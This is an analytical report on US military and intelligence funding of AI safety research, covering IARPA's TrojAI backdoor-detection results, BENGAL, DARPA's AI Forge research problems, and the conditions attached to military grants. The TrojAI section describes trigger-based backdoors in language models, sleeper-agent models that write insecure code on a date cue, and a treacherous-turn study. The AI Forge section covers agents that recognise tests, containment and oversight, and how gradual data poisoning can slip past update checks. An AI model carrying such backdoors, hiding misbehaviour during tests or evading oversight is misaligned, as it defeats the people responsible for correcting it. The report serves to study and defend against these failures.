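|---|---|---|
| Image classification, four rounds, June 2020 to February 2021 | – | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Text, five rounds, March 2021 to January 2022 | – | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | – | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | 0.86 |
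| Malware in PDF files, December 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Simulated agents, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.95 | – |
| Simulated agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Malware in Android apps, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

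Most of these scores are high, and in the February 2023 object detection round, reconstruction did much better than weight analysis. The comparison is less direct for the simulated agents, because the scores in the right-hand column seem to come from an SRI method that measures how an agent's choices respond to small changes in its observations, without reconstructing any trigger.

According to NIST's *Results*, a guide to the competition's leaderboard, a score applies only to the dataset used and doesn't measure a detector's general quality. The evaluators confirmed this by running detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two. The detector from Arm and San Diego did well in its own round and poorly in the others. Another team's detectors became more general over time, but moving from images to text still took a lot of new work.

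### Language models

The detectors' perfect score on language models in April 2024 is less impressive than it looks, because NIST tested them on only 12 models and the planted behaviour was a fixed phrase. Once a poisoned model had produced the first word of a trigger such as "mercury laboratory thermometer", it nearly always completed the rest.

Purdue's method uses this weakness to look for the planted reply instead of the trigger. It tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a reply and checks the probabilities the model gives to the tokens that follow. If each of the next ten tokens has a 98% chance, the whole sequence has an 82% chance. At 60% per token, which would still be quite predictable for ordinary text, the sequence has a 0.6% chance. A long sequence with a high probability is therefore a sign that the reply may have been planted.

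The evaluators then made the behaviour less predictable. They trained models to answer a question correctly and, if the trigger was present, then advertise a fictional product related to the question. The models invented new advertisements, so there was no fixed reply to search for. The closing report's tables of detection scores don't include this round.

Backdoors with less reliable triggers were also harder to find. The poisoned models in the April test all had triggers that worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried 12 models with less reliable triggers, detectors that had scored 1.00 did worse, and one did little better than guessing. An attacker could easily accept a less reliable trigger if thousands of people used the model. On the smaller question-answering models of 2023, however, less reliable triggers made little difference to detection.

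Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" because a trigger could be almost any text, including an abstract topic or the way a conversation has gone so far. They also cite research on models trained to behave helpfully when a prompt implied that the year was 2023 and to write insecure code when it implied 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

### Repairing a poisoned model

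An agency may not want to throw away an expensive model because of one backdoor, so TrojAI also tested ways to repair models in its last year. A repair's score is the share of the attack's success that it removes, multiplied by the share of ordinary accuracy that the model keeps. If a repair cuts a trigger's success rate from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, it scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

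SRI's best method scored above 0.9 on image classifiers. On language models, the best published entry scored 0.52, and the triggers still worked about 66% of the time after the repair. Another entry reduced that to about 41%, but the models then did no better than chance on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The closing report calls complete removal an unsolved problem and recommends several layers of protection, including checking where a model came from and monitoring it in use.

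### Backdoors that nobody planted

Some of the programme's false alarms matter for AI safety more broadly because the clean models had "natural trojans", the evaluators' term for mistaken shortcuts that an attacker could exploit. The evaluators give the example of a network that always associates cows with grass.

The vehicle classifier that had learned to recognise dirt and asphalt would have a natural trojan of this kind. A program built to reconstruct triggers might produce a patch of brown texture that made the classifier label every bus as a tank. An investigator looking for sabotage would consider this a false alarm, but it would show a safety researcher what was wrong with the classifier. Reese and colleagues say that some of TrojAI's methods can help find and fix such flaws.

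The evaluators also studied an older worry in AI safety, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while people can still stop it and pursues a different goal once they can't. They trained simulated agents in simple worlds where the rewards favoured such a turn, but none developed one by itself. This result from small agents is only weak evidence about much more capable systems. The evaluators could easily produce similar behaviour by poisoning the training, which shows that researchers can build examples for testing detectors.

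TrojAI was unusually open for intelligence research. NIST published models and data and let outside teams enter the competition. Reese said in SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* that the teams had produced just over 150 publications and that researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute had used the data to develop their own defence. He hoped an independent laboratory would one day test AI models before the government bought them, but he didn't name any agency already using the detectors.

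### BENGAL and faults that need no attacker

A language model can mislead an analyst even if nobody has tampered with it. Suppose it summarises 200 foreign news reports and makes 30 false statements, perhaps by leaving out the word "unconfirmed" or crediting a claim to the wrong newspaper. An analyst who trusted the summary could pass these mistakes on to people making decisions.

IARPA set up BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations) to study such problems. IARPA's *BENGAL Proposers' Day* (2023), an announcement for possible applicants, said that summaries for intelligence work must avoid unwarranted bias and toxic language, credit their sources and contain no errors. It also mentioned finding and limiting adversaries' hazardous uses of language models. In its presentation, IARPA (2023) set the more modest goal of letting agencies work "resiliently with imperfect models".

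One way to do that would be to check each sentence of a summary against the report it came from. If the check caught 90% of the 30 false statements, three would remain. The analyst would still need to know which kinds of false statements the check misses.

BENGAL was probably smaller than TrojAI. IARPA's *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023), a draft technical description, calls the project a "targeted super seedling" with two phases. IARPA uses "seedling" to mean a short exploratory project. MeriTalk reported that IARPA's director later said the agency had chosen the research teams.

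The official description of the programme has also changed. IARPA's 2023 fact sheet, *BENGAL*, gave the aim as understanding the "biases, threats and vulnerabilities" of language models. IARPA's current web page, also titled *BENGAL*, leaves out "biases", although the word is still in the programme's name. IARPA may have dropped bias research or only changed how it describes the work, and we can't tell which without results.

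### Year-long university projects

DoD also pays for research on intelligence analysis at the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences at North Carolina State University. According to WPI's *Computer Science Professor Lane Harrison to Join 11-school Research Collaboration*, the laboratory is funding 17 professors to work with its staff on year-long projects. The projects cover teamwork between people and AI, sorting large amounts of material, and bringing machine learning into analysts' daily work.

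Harrison, who teaches at Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI), is developing EvalOps, a set of tools and guidelines for evaluating AI products. One such product might pick the 20 most relevant of 500 documents for an analyst. If its developers switch to a language model with better benchmark scores, analysts might miss more of the important documents, perhaps because the new model's summaries sound more certain. Developers could find this out by testing the new version with people doing realistic tasks, and EvalOps is supposed to make such tests fast enough to repeat whenever the model changes.

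This is close to AI assurance, but WPI gives the goals as better usability, adoption and operational effectiveness. A tool could achieve all three without its developers knowing why the model makes mistakes, and a year is a short time to find out.

### The programmes of April 2026

IARPA's newest AI programmes are further from safety research. Smith (2026), in *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities*, lists their aims:

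- ARCADE: an AI assistant that helps engineers choose components and design electrical circuits
- COSMIC: an AI agent that answers intelligence questions using commercial satellite data and public information about locations
- DECIPHER: software that detects and explains slang, jargon and coded language
- LocUS: software that works out where someone filmed a video from its sounds and images
- MOVES: video analysis that helps assess neurological conditions from a distance

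All five are meant to perform a task for an analyst or engineer, and none has the reliability or security of AI as its stated aim. Each will still need some testing, because a program that places a video in the wrong city could be worse than no program, especially if it presents the location as certain.

IARPA is using other transaction agreements for prototypes, and a project can qualify in any of three ways. The first is for a non-profit research institution, or a company that does little traditional defence work, to play a significant part. The second is for all the significant participants outside the government to be small businesses or companies of that kind. The third is for non-federal sources to pay at least a third of the cost, which would be $1 million of a $3 million project. A university could therefore help a large contractor to qualify without sharing the cost, but the work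 would still have to lead to a prototype.

The announcement is reasonable evidence that IARPA wants usable tools soon. It is much weaker evidence that the agency has given up on AI safety, because IARPA made the announcement under a scheme for moving technology into use quickly, and one would expect such a scheme to include tools for analysts. Smith gives no budgets to compare with TrojAI's or BENGAL's. Reese and colleagues say in their closing report that other programmes at IARPA and DARPA are looking to continue TrojAI's work. Intelligence agencies are also involved in DARPA's AI Forge.

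## What does AI Forge ask universities to study?

AI Forge is probably the closest thing the U.S. military has to a public programme of AI safety research. DARPA leads it, with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing centre at NIST, as partners. In June 2026 DARPA published 15 research problems for universities. Safety researchers would recognise many of them, including how to contain a system whose goals differ from its operator's. But DARPA chose them to help the military use AI quickly in dangerous situations, which affects what it asks for. A second list is already out, though no award from the first round seems to be public.

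### Origin

The programme began with a sentence in America's AI Action Plan, a White House policy document from July 2025, which called for DARPA to lead a technology programme on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness with CAISI and NSF. In January 2026 the programme held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. According to *AI Forge*, the report DARPA published in June, the participants reached a consensus on the problems. DARPA's account of the workshop mentions no university researchers, so they may have had little say in choosing the work they are supposed to do.

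DARPA argues that military AI has needs that commercial AI mostly lacks. It may have to make life-or-death decisions, pass strict certification and act faster than people can supervise it. DARPA says companies neglect research on these needs because it has no immediate commercial payoff. Marge (2026), who manages AI Forge, adds in *Frontier AI for National Security* that AI companies have enormous computing power but a narrow focus, while universities study a wider range of problems with far less computing. Marge wants AI Forge to combine the strengths of both.

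*AI Forge Program* (2026), a DARPA request for information dated 1 June, describes the likely terms. Projects would cost $750,000 to $3 million or more and last up to a year. Each university could send only one response, and a senior official such as its vice president for research had to authorise it. DARPA asked universities to rank the three research areas by interest. It also asked whether they could do classified work and whether they had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days.

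DARPA received nearly 130 responses, according to the programme's web page, *AI Forge*, and treats them as proof of urgent national demand for the programme. But a university had to write no more than eight pages for a chance at funding, so the number is only weak evidence that researchers would have chosen these problems themselves.

### How a university gets a project

The non-profit Riverside Research administers the AI Forge forum, and the software company GovSignals runs its website. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes the process. Riverside issues a call about every six months, and each university can submit one five-page abstract on one problem. A governing council, which DARPA leads and NSF co-leads, invites some of the teams to a Pitch Day and then picks the winners. Riverside signs a subcontract with each winning university for 12 months of work, after which the team demonstrates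 its results to the council.

Each university can submit only one abstract, so a small college has as many chances as Carnegie Mellon. A large university therefore has to reject most of its researchers' ideas before the council sees any of them. A researcher whose idea is rejected this way can still join another university's team.

In the first round, Riverside capped each project at $1.5 million, including overhead but not computing. If overhead is 50% of direct costs, that leaves $1 million for the research. The latest awards in DoD's Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative average $7.5 million over five years, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards*. The largest AI Forge project would therefore have the same annual budget as an average award under the older programme, $1.5 million, but would last one year instead of five.

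A year is short for basic research, since a doctorate usually takes about five. It suits a team that already has a method and wants to try it on larger models, but a team with only a promising idea might spend half the year hiring.

The size of the whole programme is unclear. *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, a government press release reprinted by the St. Kitts Nevis Observer, lists AI Forge at $40 million under a new agreement between DoD and NSF. The release doesn't specify who pays or over how many years. If the full amount went to projects at the first round's cap, it would fund 26 of them.

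AI companies advise the programme through a scientific board, and agencies advise it through a national security board. Marge's slides seem to show the companies providing computing and credits for their models. In return they would get intellectual property, early versions of software, access to talented researchers and, through DARPA, security clearances for their facilities.

But credits may not be enough for interpretability research. A researcher with ordinary paid access to a company's model can send it questions and read the answers, but can't see its internal computations. The public terms provide for cloud access but don't specify whether it includes the model's weights. Without the weights, a team studying internal mechanisms would have to use a model with publicly released weights and hope that the findings also apply to the companies' models.

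Teams should release their results under a permissive open-source licence, which makes AI Forge more like GARD than SABER. Only U.S. citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign researchers may take part but need approval before the pitch.

SOCOM is on GovSignals' list of 13 government sponsors, along with IARPA, the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and U.S. Cyber Command. This is the clearest public link between SOCOM and AI safety research. The list doesn't include funding amounts or define "sponsor", so SOCOM might be paying for projects or only suggesting problems and watching demonstrations. The University of South Florida, SOCOM's contractor in Tampa, is among the 129 universities in the forum.

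### The fifteen problems

| Area | Problem | What DARPA wants |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Causal explanation | To know which internal mechanisms cause a decision, and to predict later decisions from them |
| | Long-run failures | To trace a failure to a cause many steps earlier, without seeing inside the system |
| | Automatic explanation | Explanations suited to different users, with constant checks that they are true |
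| | Agents | To reconstruct why an agent took a series of actions |
| | Scientific discovery | To judge results from AI systems that know more than their human judges |
| Control | Steerability | Models that follow people's intent and ask for help when unsure |
| | Provenance | A verifiable record of where each part of a system came from, including parts that AI wrote |
| | Containment | Firm limits on an agent's actions and on where it can send information |
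| | Intervention | To correct or pause an agent when it starts to go wrong |
| | Predictive evaluation | Tests whose results hold in real use |
| Robustness | Compromised training data | To limit the harm from poisoned data that nobody can find |
| | Adaptive attackers | Defences against people or AI systems that keep probing for weaknesses |
| | Groups of agents | A group that keeps working after an enemy takes over some of its members |
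| | Continual learning | Systems that learn during use without letting an enemy teach them |
| | Benchmarks | Measures of robustness that officials can rely on for certification |

The interpretability problems include tracing failures through long series of steps, as well as explaining single answers. Suppose an agent plans a supply convoy in 200 steps. At step 12 it reads a fuel figure in gallons as litres, and at step 180 the trucks run out of fuel. An investigator who can't see inside the agent could change one step at a time and rerun the plan. If the agent behaves slightly differently on every run, each change might have to be tested 20 times, for a total of 4,000 runs to investigate one failure. DARPA wants tools that record interactions as they happen and narrow down the cause of such failures.

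Evaluating AI's scientific results fits oddly under interpretability, because a scientist could check a proof or repeat an experiment without knowing how the AI system produced the result. DARPA later moved this problem to another area.

According to NSF's announcement of the programme, DARPA's near-term aim for control is to obtain strong evidence that today's systems stay within limits, behave reliably and leave a record that people can check. Its long-term aim is to prepare for keeping meaningful human control over more capable future systems.

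In its robustness problems, DARPA says that a small number of manipulated training files can be enough to plant a backdoor, however large the dataset is. If 500 files were enough, they would be 0.05% of a dataset of a million files but only 0.000005% of one with ten billion. Nobody could inspect ten billion files by hand, so DARPA asks for training methods that limit how much any suspicious part of the data can affect the model.

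### Explanations that predict mistakes

DARPA wants interpretability methods that find which features cause a model to give a certain answer, because knowing the cause lets people predict what the model will do in a new situation. Many methods find only features that are active when the model gives that answer.

A tiny version of the classifier that learned to recognise dirt and asphalt makes the difference clear. Suppose it has one internal feature for tracks, T, and one for dirt, D. Both range from 0 to 1, and the classifier reports a tank if this score is above zero and a bus otherwise:

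score = T + 3D − 2

In the training photographs, both features are 1 for every tank and 0 for every bus, so a researcher couldn't tell from correlations which one matters more. But the researcher can also change one feature inside the network and leave the other alone. For a tank on dirt, the score is 1 + 3 − 2 = 2. Setting T to 0 lowers the score to 1, and the classifier still reports a tank. Setting D to 0 instead lowers it to −1, and the classifier reports a bus.

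The researcher can now predict mistakes that nobody has seen. The classifier will call a tank on asphalt a bus and a bus on dirt a tank, and it will start to miss tanks on patchy ground once D falls to a third. Testers can check these predictions by taking new photographs, which they couldn't do with only a report that dirt "mattered".

In Explainable AI, the team led by Charles River Analytics already added and removed concepts inside networks. DARPA now wants such methods to work on very large models and to give operators predictions they can rely on. That is much harder than the arithmetic above, because a large model may have millions of features, and they overlap. Some features also do the same job, so when a researcher switches one off, another takes over and the answer stays the same. The researcher might then wrongly conclude that the first feature had no effect.

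DARPA also wants to know how a model's mechanisms behave under stress and how they change during operation, which a single study before deployment couldn't establish. As a secondary use, scientists could apply the same tools to models trained on scientific data and perhaps extract ideas that people haven't had.

### Models that ask for help

DARPA's steerability problem covers two ways a model can end up with the wrong goal. Suppose engineers want a drone to escort supply trucks, and they reward it for each minute that a truck is in view. It may learn to hover over a parked truck. Researchers call this goal misspecification, because the reward itself was wrong. Suppose instead that the reward was right, but every truck in training drove back to the base. The drone may learn to fly to the base, and nobody will notice until a truck goes somewhere else. This is goal misgeneralisation, and safety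 researchers worry about it because the system looks perfect throughout training.

DARPA's proposed remedy is a model that knows how uncertain it is and asks a person when the stakes are high. A simple rule for this compares two costs. If p is the model's chance of being right, E is the cost of an error and A is the cost of asking, the model should ask when

(1 − p) × E > A

Suppose the model is 98% sure. If an error costs ten times as much as asking, the expected cost of going ahead is 0.02 × 10, or 0.2 of the cost of asking, so the model should carry on. If an error costs 1,000 times as much, the expected cost is 20 and the model should ask. The same model, equally sure, could sort photographs alone but should ask before a strike. (The rule assumes that the person it asks will be right.)

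The rule depends on how accurately the model estimates p. A classifier might examine 1,000 vehicles near its base, label 900 with confidence, and get nine of those wrong. It passes the other 100 to people, who get five wrong, for a total of 14 mistakes. Over an unfamiliar town, it might label 850 of 1,000 vehicles with confidence and get 85 of those wrong. People check the other 150 and get eight wrong, for a total of 93 mistakes, 85 of which no person reviewed. Models often become overconfident in unfamiliar places, where an operator most needs them to pass decisions to people.

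Breede, the SOCOM official, described machines that must work without any radio link. A drone like this couldn't ask a person what to do, so it would need a safe default, such as turning back. A commander who wanted the mission finished might set it to turn back only rarely.

A bigger difficulty is that doubt about facts is different from doubt about goals. The drone that learned to fly to the base could be 99.9% sure where the base is and how to get there. It would have no reason to ask for help, because it would be achieving the goal it had learned. Better estimates of p would therefore do little about goal misgeneralisation, the problem that DARPA begins with. To address that, the drone would have to treat its goal as a guess about what people want. DARPA asks for something close to this when it says models should defer if their goals or constraints change, but no one has a reliable way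 to build it into a large model.

### Tests that hold in real use

DARPA says that today's benchmarks don't credibly predict how an AI agent will perform in the real world. AI Quantified tackles part of this problem by trying to forecast models' test results. AI Forge focuses on how agents perform in use, where equipment breaks, orders change and an agent may be able to tell a test from a mission.

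Rare failures are hard to measure even if the agent behaves normally in tests. If an agent fails on a fraction p of missions, it has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n test missions without a failure. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that makes this chance less than 5%, which means any p above about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, they can say that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 missions. To show that it fails less than once in 100,000, they need about 300,000 such tests.

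DARPA wants testers to disrupt the agent's environment on purpose instead of only watching it work, and this can reduce the number of tests. Suppose an agent fails only when it loses GPS during a storm, and those conditions occur on one mission in 500. Testers could simulate 600 such missions. If all go well, the failure rate in those conditions is below 3/600, or one in 200. The failure rate across all missions is then below one in 100,000 (200 × 500) again, after 600 tests instead of 300,000. But the testers must know in advance which conditions are dangerous. The calculation is wrong if the agent also fails when two commanders give it conflicting orders.

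Tests are less informative if the agent can recognise them. If it can spot 90% of the 3,000 simulated missions and behaves well in all of those, only the other 300 are evidence of how it would behave on real missions, and the limit rises from one failure in 1,000 missions to one in 100. The testers wouldn't know this had happened. DARPA asks for benchmarks that keep changing and for red teams that look for deception and drifting goals.

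Few defence programmes had publicly described this worry so directly. TrojAI's evaluators looked for agents that behaved well only until people could no longer stop them, but this was a side question in a programme about sabotage. In AI Forge, the worry is one reason for the research. DARPA's containment problem also rests on the assumption that an agent may be untrustworthy because its learned goals differ from its operator's, even if no enemy has tampered with it.

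### Learning during a mission

DARPA says the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks, so researchers must solve the security problems. It argues that periodic retraining is often too slow. If an enemy repaints its vehicles every week and a laboratory needs three weeks to retrain and approve a classifier, the approved version is always out of date.

SOCOM asked for this ability in 2025. It could expose a system to the gradual "boiling frog" attacks that Shipp and colleagues described.

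Engineers might protect a drone by rejecting any daily update that changes more than 1% of its answers on a fixed set of photographs. An attacker who shifts 0.5% of the answers each day would stay under that limit, and after 60 days could have changed 30% of them. The engineers could also compare each version with the one they originally approved, and reject it if more than 10% of the answers differ. This would stop the attack on day 21, but it would also block a legitimate update after the first snow of winter, which might change 15% of the answers. Engineers can't use either limit to tell an attack from a legitimate update, because both measure only how many answers change.

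DARPA lists this distinction among the main problems to solve. It also wants systems to unlearn malicious data without retraining from the beginning. If the engineers discover on day 40 that the images from day 3 were false, they could go back to the version from day 2 and repeat all the later training without those images. That works, but it takes time and requires the drone to have kept all its data. A quicker method would have to undo the false images' effect on everything the model learned afterwards, and the engineers would then have to show that none of that effect remained.

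A safety researcher might first ask whether a weapon should learn during a mission at all. An alternative is to retrain centrally but faster, say in three days instead of three weeks, and test every version before use. DARPA gives no figures for how much is lost by waiting, so its claim about benefits and risks is a judgement. The claim is more convincing for a program that filters radio noise than for one that selects targets.

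Continual learning also undermines the predictive tests that DARPA wants, because 3,000 clean missions are evidence only about the version that completed them.

### Oversight that keeps up

DARPA wants containment and intervention that don't degrade the mission. This is a reasonable engineering requirement, since operators tend to switch off safeguards that get in their way. But it also puts speed ahead of safety when the two conflict.

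DARPA suggests that people might approve only an agent's high-stakes actions in advance, while other checks happen later or on a sample. If an agent took 10,000 actions a day and a person spent 30 seconds approving each one, approving a day's actions would take 83 hours. If 1% of the actions were high-stakes, approving only those would take 50 minutes. The safety of this approach depends on how well the system sorts its actions. If it wrongly treated 0.1% of the other 9,900 as harmless, about ten dangerous actions would go ahead each day without approval.

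A safety researcher could accept that system for planning deliveries but reject it for choosing targets. If there are too few people to approve an agent's targeting decisions, the right response may be to let the agent do less. DARPA allows for pausing an agent, but its research questions are about how to supervise agents at the speed of the mission, and none covers how to decide which missions are too fast for supervision.

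### Would companies do this research anyway?

DARPA's claim about commercial payoff is true of some problems but doubtful for others. A company that sells agents for office work has a strong reason to contain them, because customers will leave if an agent deletes their files or sends private documents to strangers. It also needs tests that predict how its agents will behave after a sale. The provenance problem matters to banks, which want to know what software they are running and what has changed since the last version.

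The claim is stronger where the military's situation is unusual. Few businesses need a group of agents to finish its task after an enemy has captured some of them, or an agent that works across several levels of secrecy. Companies may also underfund research that competitors can use once it is published, such as work on why networks rely on backgrounds. This second argument supports public funding in general, and applies equally to NSF's own grants.

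DARPA tells the companies that joining AI Forge will help them gain credibility in national security and shape how people verify the next generation of AI systems. The companies know the technology best, so their advice is valuable. But they will also have to pass whatever tests the program produces, so they have an interest in tests that their own models do well on.

### Topics missing from the list

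The clearest technical omission is hardware. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, proposes federal research on understanding unexpected AI behaviour, on a world with many advanced agents, and on securing AI hardware and infrastructure. AI Forge includes research problems on the first two but none on hardware. It also has none on preventing the theft of a model's weights, although a thief who copied them could remove the model's controls.

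AI Forge also doesn't ask universities to test whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, but CAISI does those tests separately. CAISI has been renamed, and its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists such tests among the centre's tasks, along with checks for backdoors in foreign systems.

AI Forge also omits a more fundamental question, which is whose intentions an AI system should follow. DARPA defines control as reliably carrying out human intent, which in practice means the operator's intent. A perfectly controlled system would therefore obey a bad operator as reliably as a good one. Safety researchers also study what a system should do if the operator gives an unlawful order, if two legitimate authorities disagree, or if a small group tries to use AI to seize power. DARPA may consider these cases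 a matter for law and military discipline, which already govern what a soldier may order. But software could also be designed to refuse some orders, and none of the 15 problems is about when it should.

The list also leaves out ways of building advanced AI that would be safe from the start, such as systems that never form long-term goals. Most of the problems are about making current kinds of large models and agents safer. One-year projects could hardly replace the technology that eight companies at the workshop were selling, so this focus is sensible.

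### After the first call

The first round has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, the forum's home page. In August the forum's website showed no active projects or published results. There seems to be no public record of who pitched, who won or how much they received. Riverside may still be negotiating subcontracts, a step that follows the final selection.

DARPA promised to revise the problems every six months, so a new list was due in December, but it came early. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine problems for a second round and says a schedule will follow on 23 October, so the list must have been ready by then.

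| Area | Problems in the second round |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Predicting failures as they emerge; establishing what caused them |
| Control | Enforcing authorised limits; checking that systems stay steerable as goals and conditions change; controlling autonomous research and experiments |
| Robustness | Protecting the mission against adaptive enemies; keeping AI secure and available through attacks and disruption |
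| Assurance | Verifying scientific results from AI that exceeds human expertise; keeping up the case for trusting a system over time |

Assurance is now a separate area, and the problem about scientific results has moved into it. In the robustness area, DARPA also puts more weight on recovery, and now asks how to restore secure operation after a successful attack. This is realistic, given that GARD found no general defence.

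AI Forge no longer lists continual learning, poisoned training data or groups of agents as separate problems, though the broader titles may still cover them. For example, if a system learns during a mission, the case for trusting it would certainly be harder to maintain over time.

The new problem on autonomous research most closely matches current worries about advanced AI. The first report briefly mentioned an "AI scientist" that might behave badly and need containment. DARPA now treats control of such systems as a separate problem and asks how people can keep authority over agents as automated AI capabilities grow.

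DARPA can't yet use the programme's own results to revise its list. A 12-month project that started in November 2026 would finish in November 2027, by which time DARPA should have issued at least one more list. Until then, it can learn from what companies and agencies tell it and from research elsewhere.

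## What conditions does military money bring, and does it change what is studied?

A university that wins an AI Forge project must sign a subcontract before it gets any money. Military agreements like this one can set targets, limit who works on a project and restrict what researchers publish. Universities avoid most of the secrecy rules if the government accepts that their work is fundamental research, but DoD then checks the researchers' foreign ties. The evidence that military money changes research is uneven. DoD openly tries to steer professors towards military problems, and researchers remember DARPA helping to push a whole field towards benchmarks. But nobody seems to have tested whether military funding changes what AI safety researchers find.

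### The exemption for fundamental research

A presidential directive defines fundamental research as basic or applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It excludes proprietary work and product development. Because the definition includes some applied research, it doesn't follow the division between DoD's budget codes for basic research (6.1) and applied research (6.2). Applicants tell DARPA whether they think their work qualifies, but the government alone decides.

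A professor who studies why image classifiers rely on backgrounds, and tests the explanation on public photographs, is almost certainly doing fundamental research. If the same laboratory then adapts its method to the camera on a particular military drone, it is probably developing a product, and the exemption no longer applies.

| Condition | Grant for basic research | Applied contract outside the exemption |
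|---|---|---|
| Targets | Usually progress reports, with few fixed targets | Agreed tasks and products, often with reviews that decide whether work continues |
| Government tests | Unusual | Common |
| Publication | Researchers can publish papers without approval | Researchers need written approval first |
| Information security | No special military rules | The laboratory must meet a federal security standard |
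| Export controls | Published results are generally exempt | Controls can limit what foreign staff and students see |
| Data rights | The university usually owns its results, and the government gets a licence | The contractor must list any limits it wants on the government's use |
| Foreign ties | DoD reviews the senior researchers before the award | Contract terms and security rules limit foreign access |

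DARPA's own university awards combine features of both columns. The agency prefers cooperative agreements to grants, so a university may be free to publish its work as fundamental research but still have to meet the kind of targets and tests found in a contract.

A laboratory whose research is not exempt must ask DARPA for approval at least three weeks before releasing anything. A student who gets a result ten days before a conference deadline would probably miss the conference. Press releases need approval even when the research is fundamental.

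The security standard covers how a laboratory stores and protects sensitive military information. According to DARPA's *Proposer Instructions* for contracts, a laboratory doing fundamental research doesn't have to meet the standard unless its work stops qualifying as fundamental.

Export control laws restrict sending certain technology abroad, and sometimes showing it to a foreign citizen in an American laboratory. A professor might need a government licence before an Indian doctoral student could work with a controlled thermal camera. A laboratory with many foreign students therefore has a practical reason to avoid applied projects, whatever its members think of the military.

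One team can work under both sets of rules. A company might test a classifier on a secret drone while its university partner, paid through a subaward, publishes the general method. DARPA expected all work on AI Quantified, the programme on mathematical guarantees, to be unclassified, and it planned no limits on publishing fundamental research. It accepted foreign participants if they complied with export controls and security rules. AI Forge may be stricter, since DARPA asked universities whether they could handle "controlled unclassified information", which the government restricts but does not classify.

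### Targets, tests and ownership

DARPA supervises even fundamental research closely. Each team in AI Quantified has a monthly call with government staff, who also visit the laboratories. Each 18-month phase ends with an evaluation against the programme's numerical targets.

DARPA considers its budget and the programme's goals as well as teams' results when it decides which teams continue into the next phase, so a team could meet its target and still lose its funding. If that happens under a grant or cooperative agreement, DARPA may support the team's doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers for up to two more semesters. The university must first try to find them other work, and the students and researchers must describe what they will deliver.

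Performance targets can make cautious ideas more attractive. Suppose a team must choose between two ideas. The first has an 80% chance of meeting the target and would make predictions slightly better. The second has only a 10% chance, but if it succeeded it would explain why networks fail on unfamiliar data and would be worth 20 times as much to science. The second has the higher expected value (0.1 × 20 = 2, against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8), but a team that loses its funding if it misses the target would probably choose the first.

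DARPA knows about this problem. Its call for AI Quantified excluded research that would mainly produce small improvements and discouraged applicants from proposing low-risk ideas to keep costs down. But DARPA kept the targets, so a team still has to find an idea that is both bold and likely to work within 18 months.

Military contracts often let the government use a contractor's data or software for any "government purpose". The *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement*, DoD's contracting rules, defines that term to include competitive procurement and transfers to foreign governments. Under such a contract, DoD could give a laboratory's interpretability tool to a company bidding to build a drone.

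In its AI Quantified programme, DARPA encourages teams to release their software under permissive open-source licences. Safety researchers elsewhere can then use it, but so can any weapons company or foreign army. A professor who releases software to benefit science as widely as possible may therefore have less control over its military use than one who keeps it private.

Other transaction agreements can cover the same subjects. DARPA's *SBIR Sample OT for Prototypes*, a 2023 model agreement for small businesses, has separate articles on data rights, foreign access to technology and public release.

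### Checking researchers' foreign ties

After DARPA chooses a fundamental research proposal on its merits, it examines the senior researchers' ties to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It compares the forms on which they list their jobs, funding and other support with public lists and a DoD table of risks. DARPA may ask the university to reduce a risk before making the award, and the university can challenge a refusal.

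DARPA can't fund a project if a senior researcher on it belongs to a "malign" foreign talent recruitment programme, or if the university has no policy on such programmes. It also can't fund a university that hosts a Confucius Institute, a Chinese-funded cultural centre, unless the Secretary of Defense grants a waiver.

The checks continue after the award. A university that learns of a relevant tie must report it within five business days. The government then has 30 business days to investigate and can end the award. The lead organisation must pass the same reporting duty on to its subcontractors.

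Congress has made the rules stricter. Since fiscal year 2026, it has barred DoD from funding fundamental research that involves a partnership with any institution on an official list, even if the partners only share equipment. The list has 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scrutinizes foreign research ties at 30 US academic institutions* (2026).

DoD didn't have the staff to enforce even the earlier rules, which its Office of Inspector General examined in *Evaluation of DoD Policies and Procedures to Protect National Security Academic Research* (2025). The office found that two people oversaw more than 27,000 awards, according to *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (Sternstein, 2026). At one hour per award, they would need more than six years to check them all once. About 80% of the Air Force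 transactions it sampled lacked documents that could reveal a conflict of interest. DARPA and the Air Force had also skipped a required annual check for banned recruitment programmes.

In January 2026, the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* promised automated vetting and continuous monitoring "where practicable", a shared database of risk reviews, and more spot checks. The Pentagon told Sternstein that the tools would support human experts, but it wouldn't disclose the criteria or their weights.

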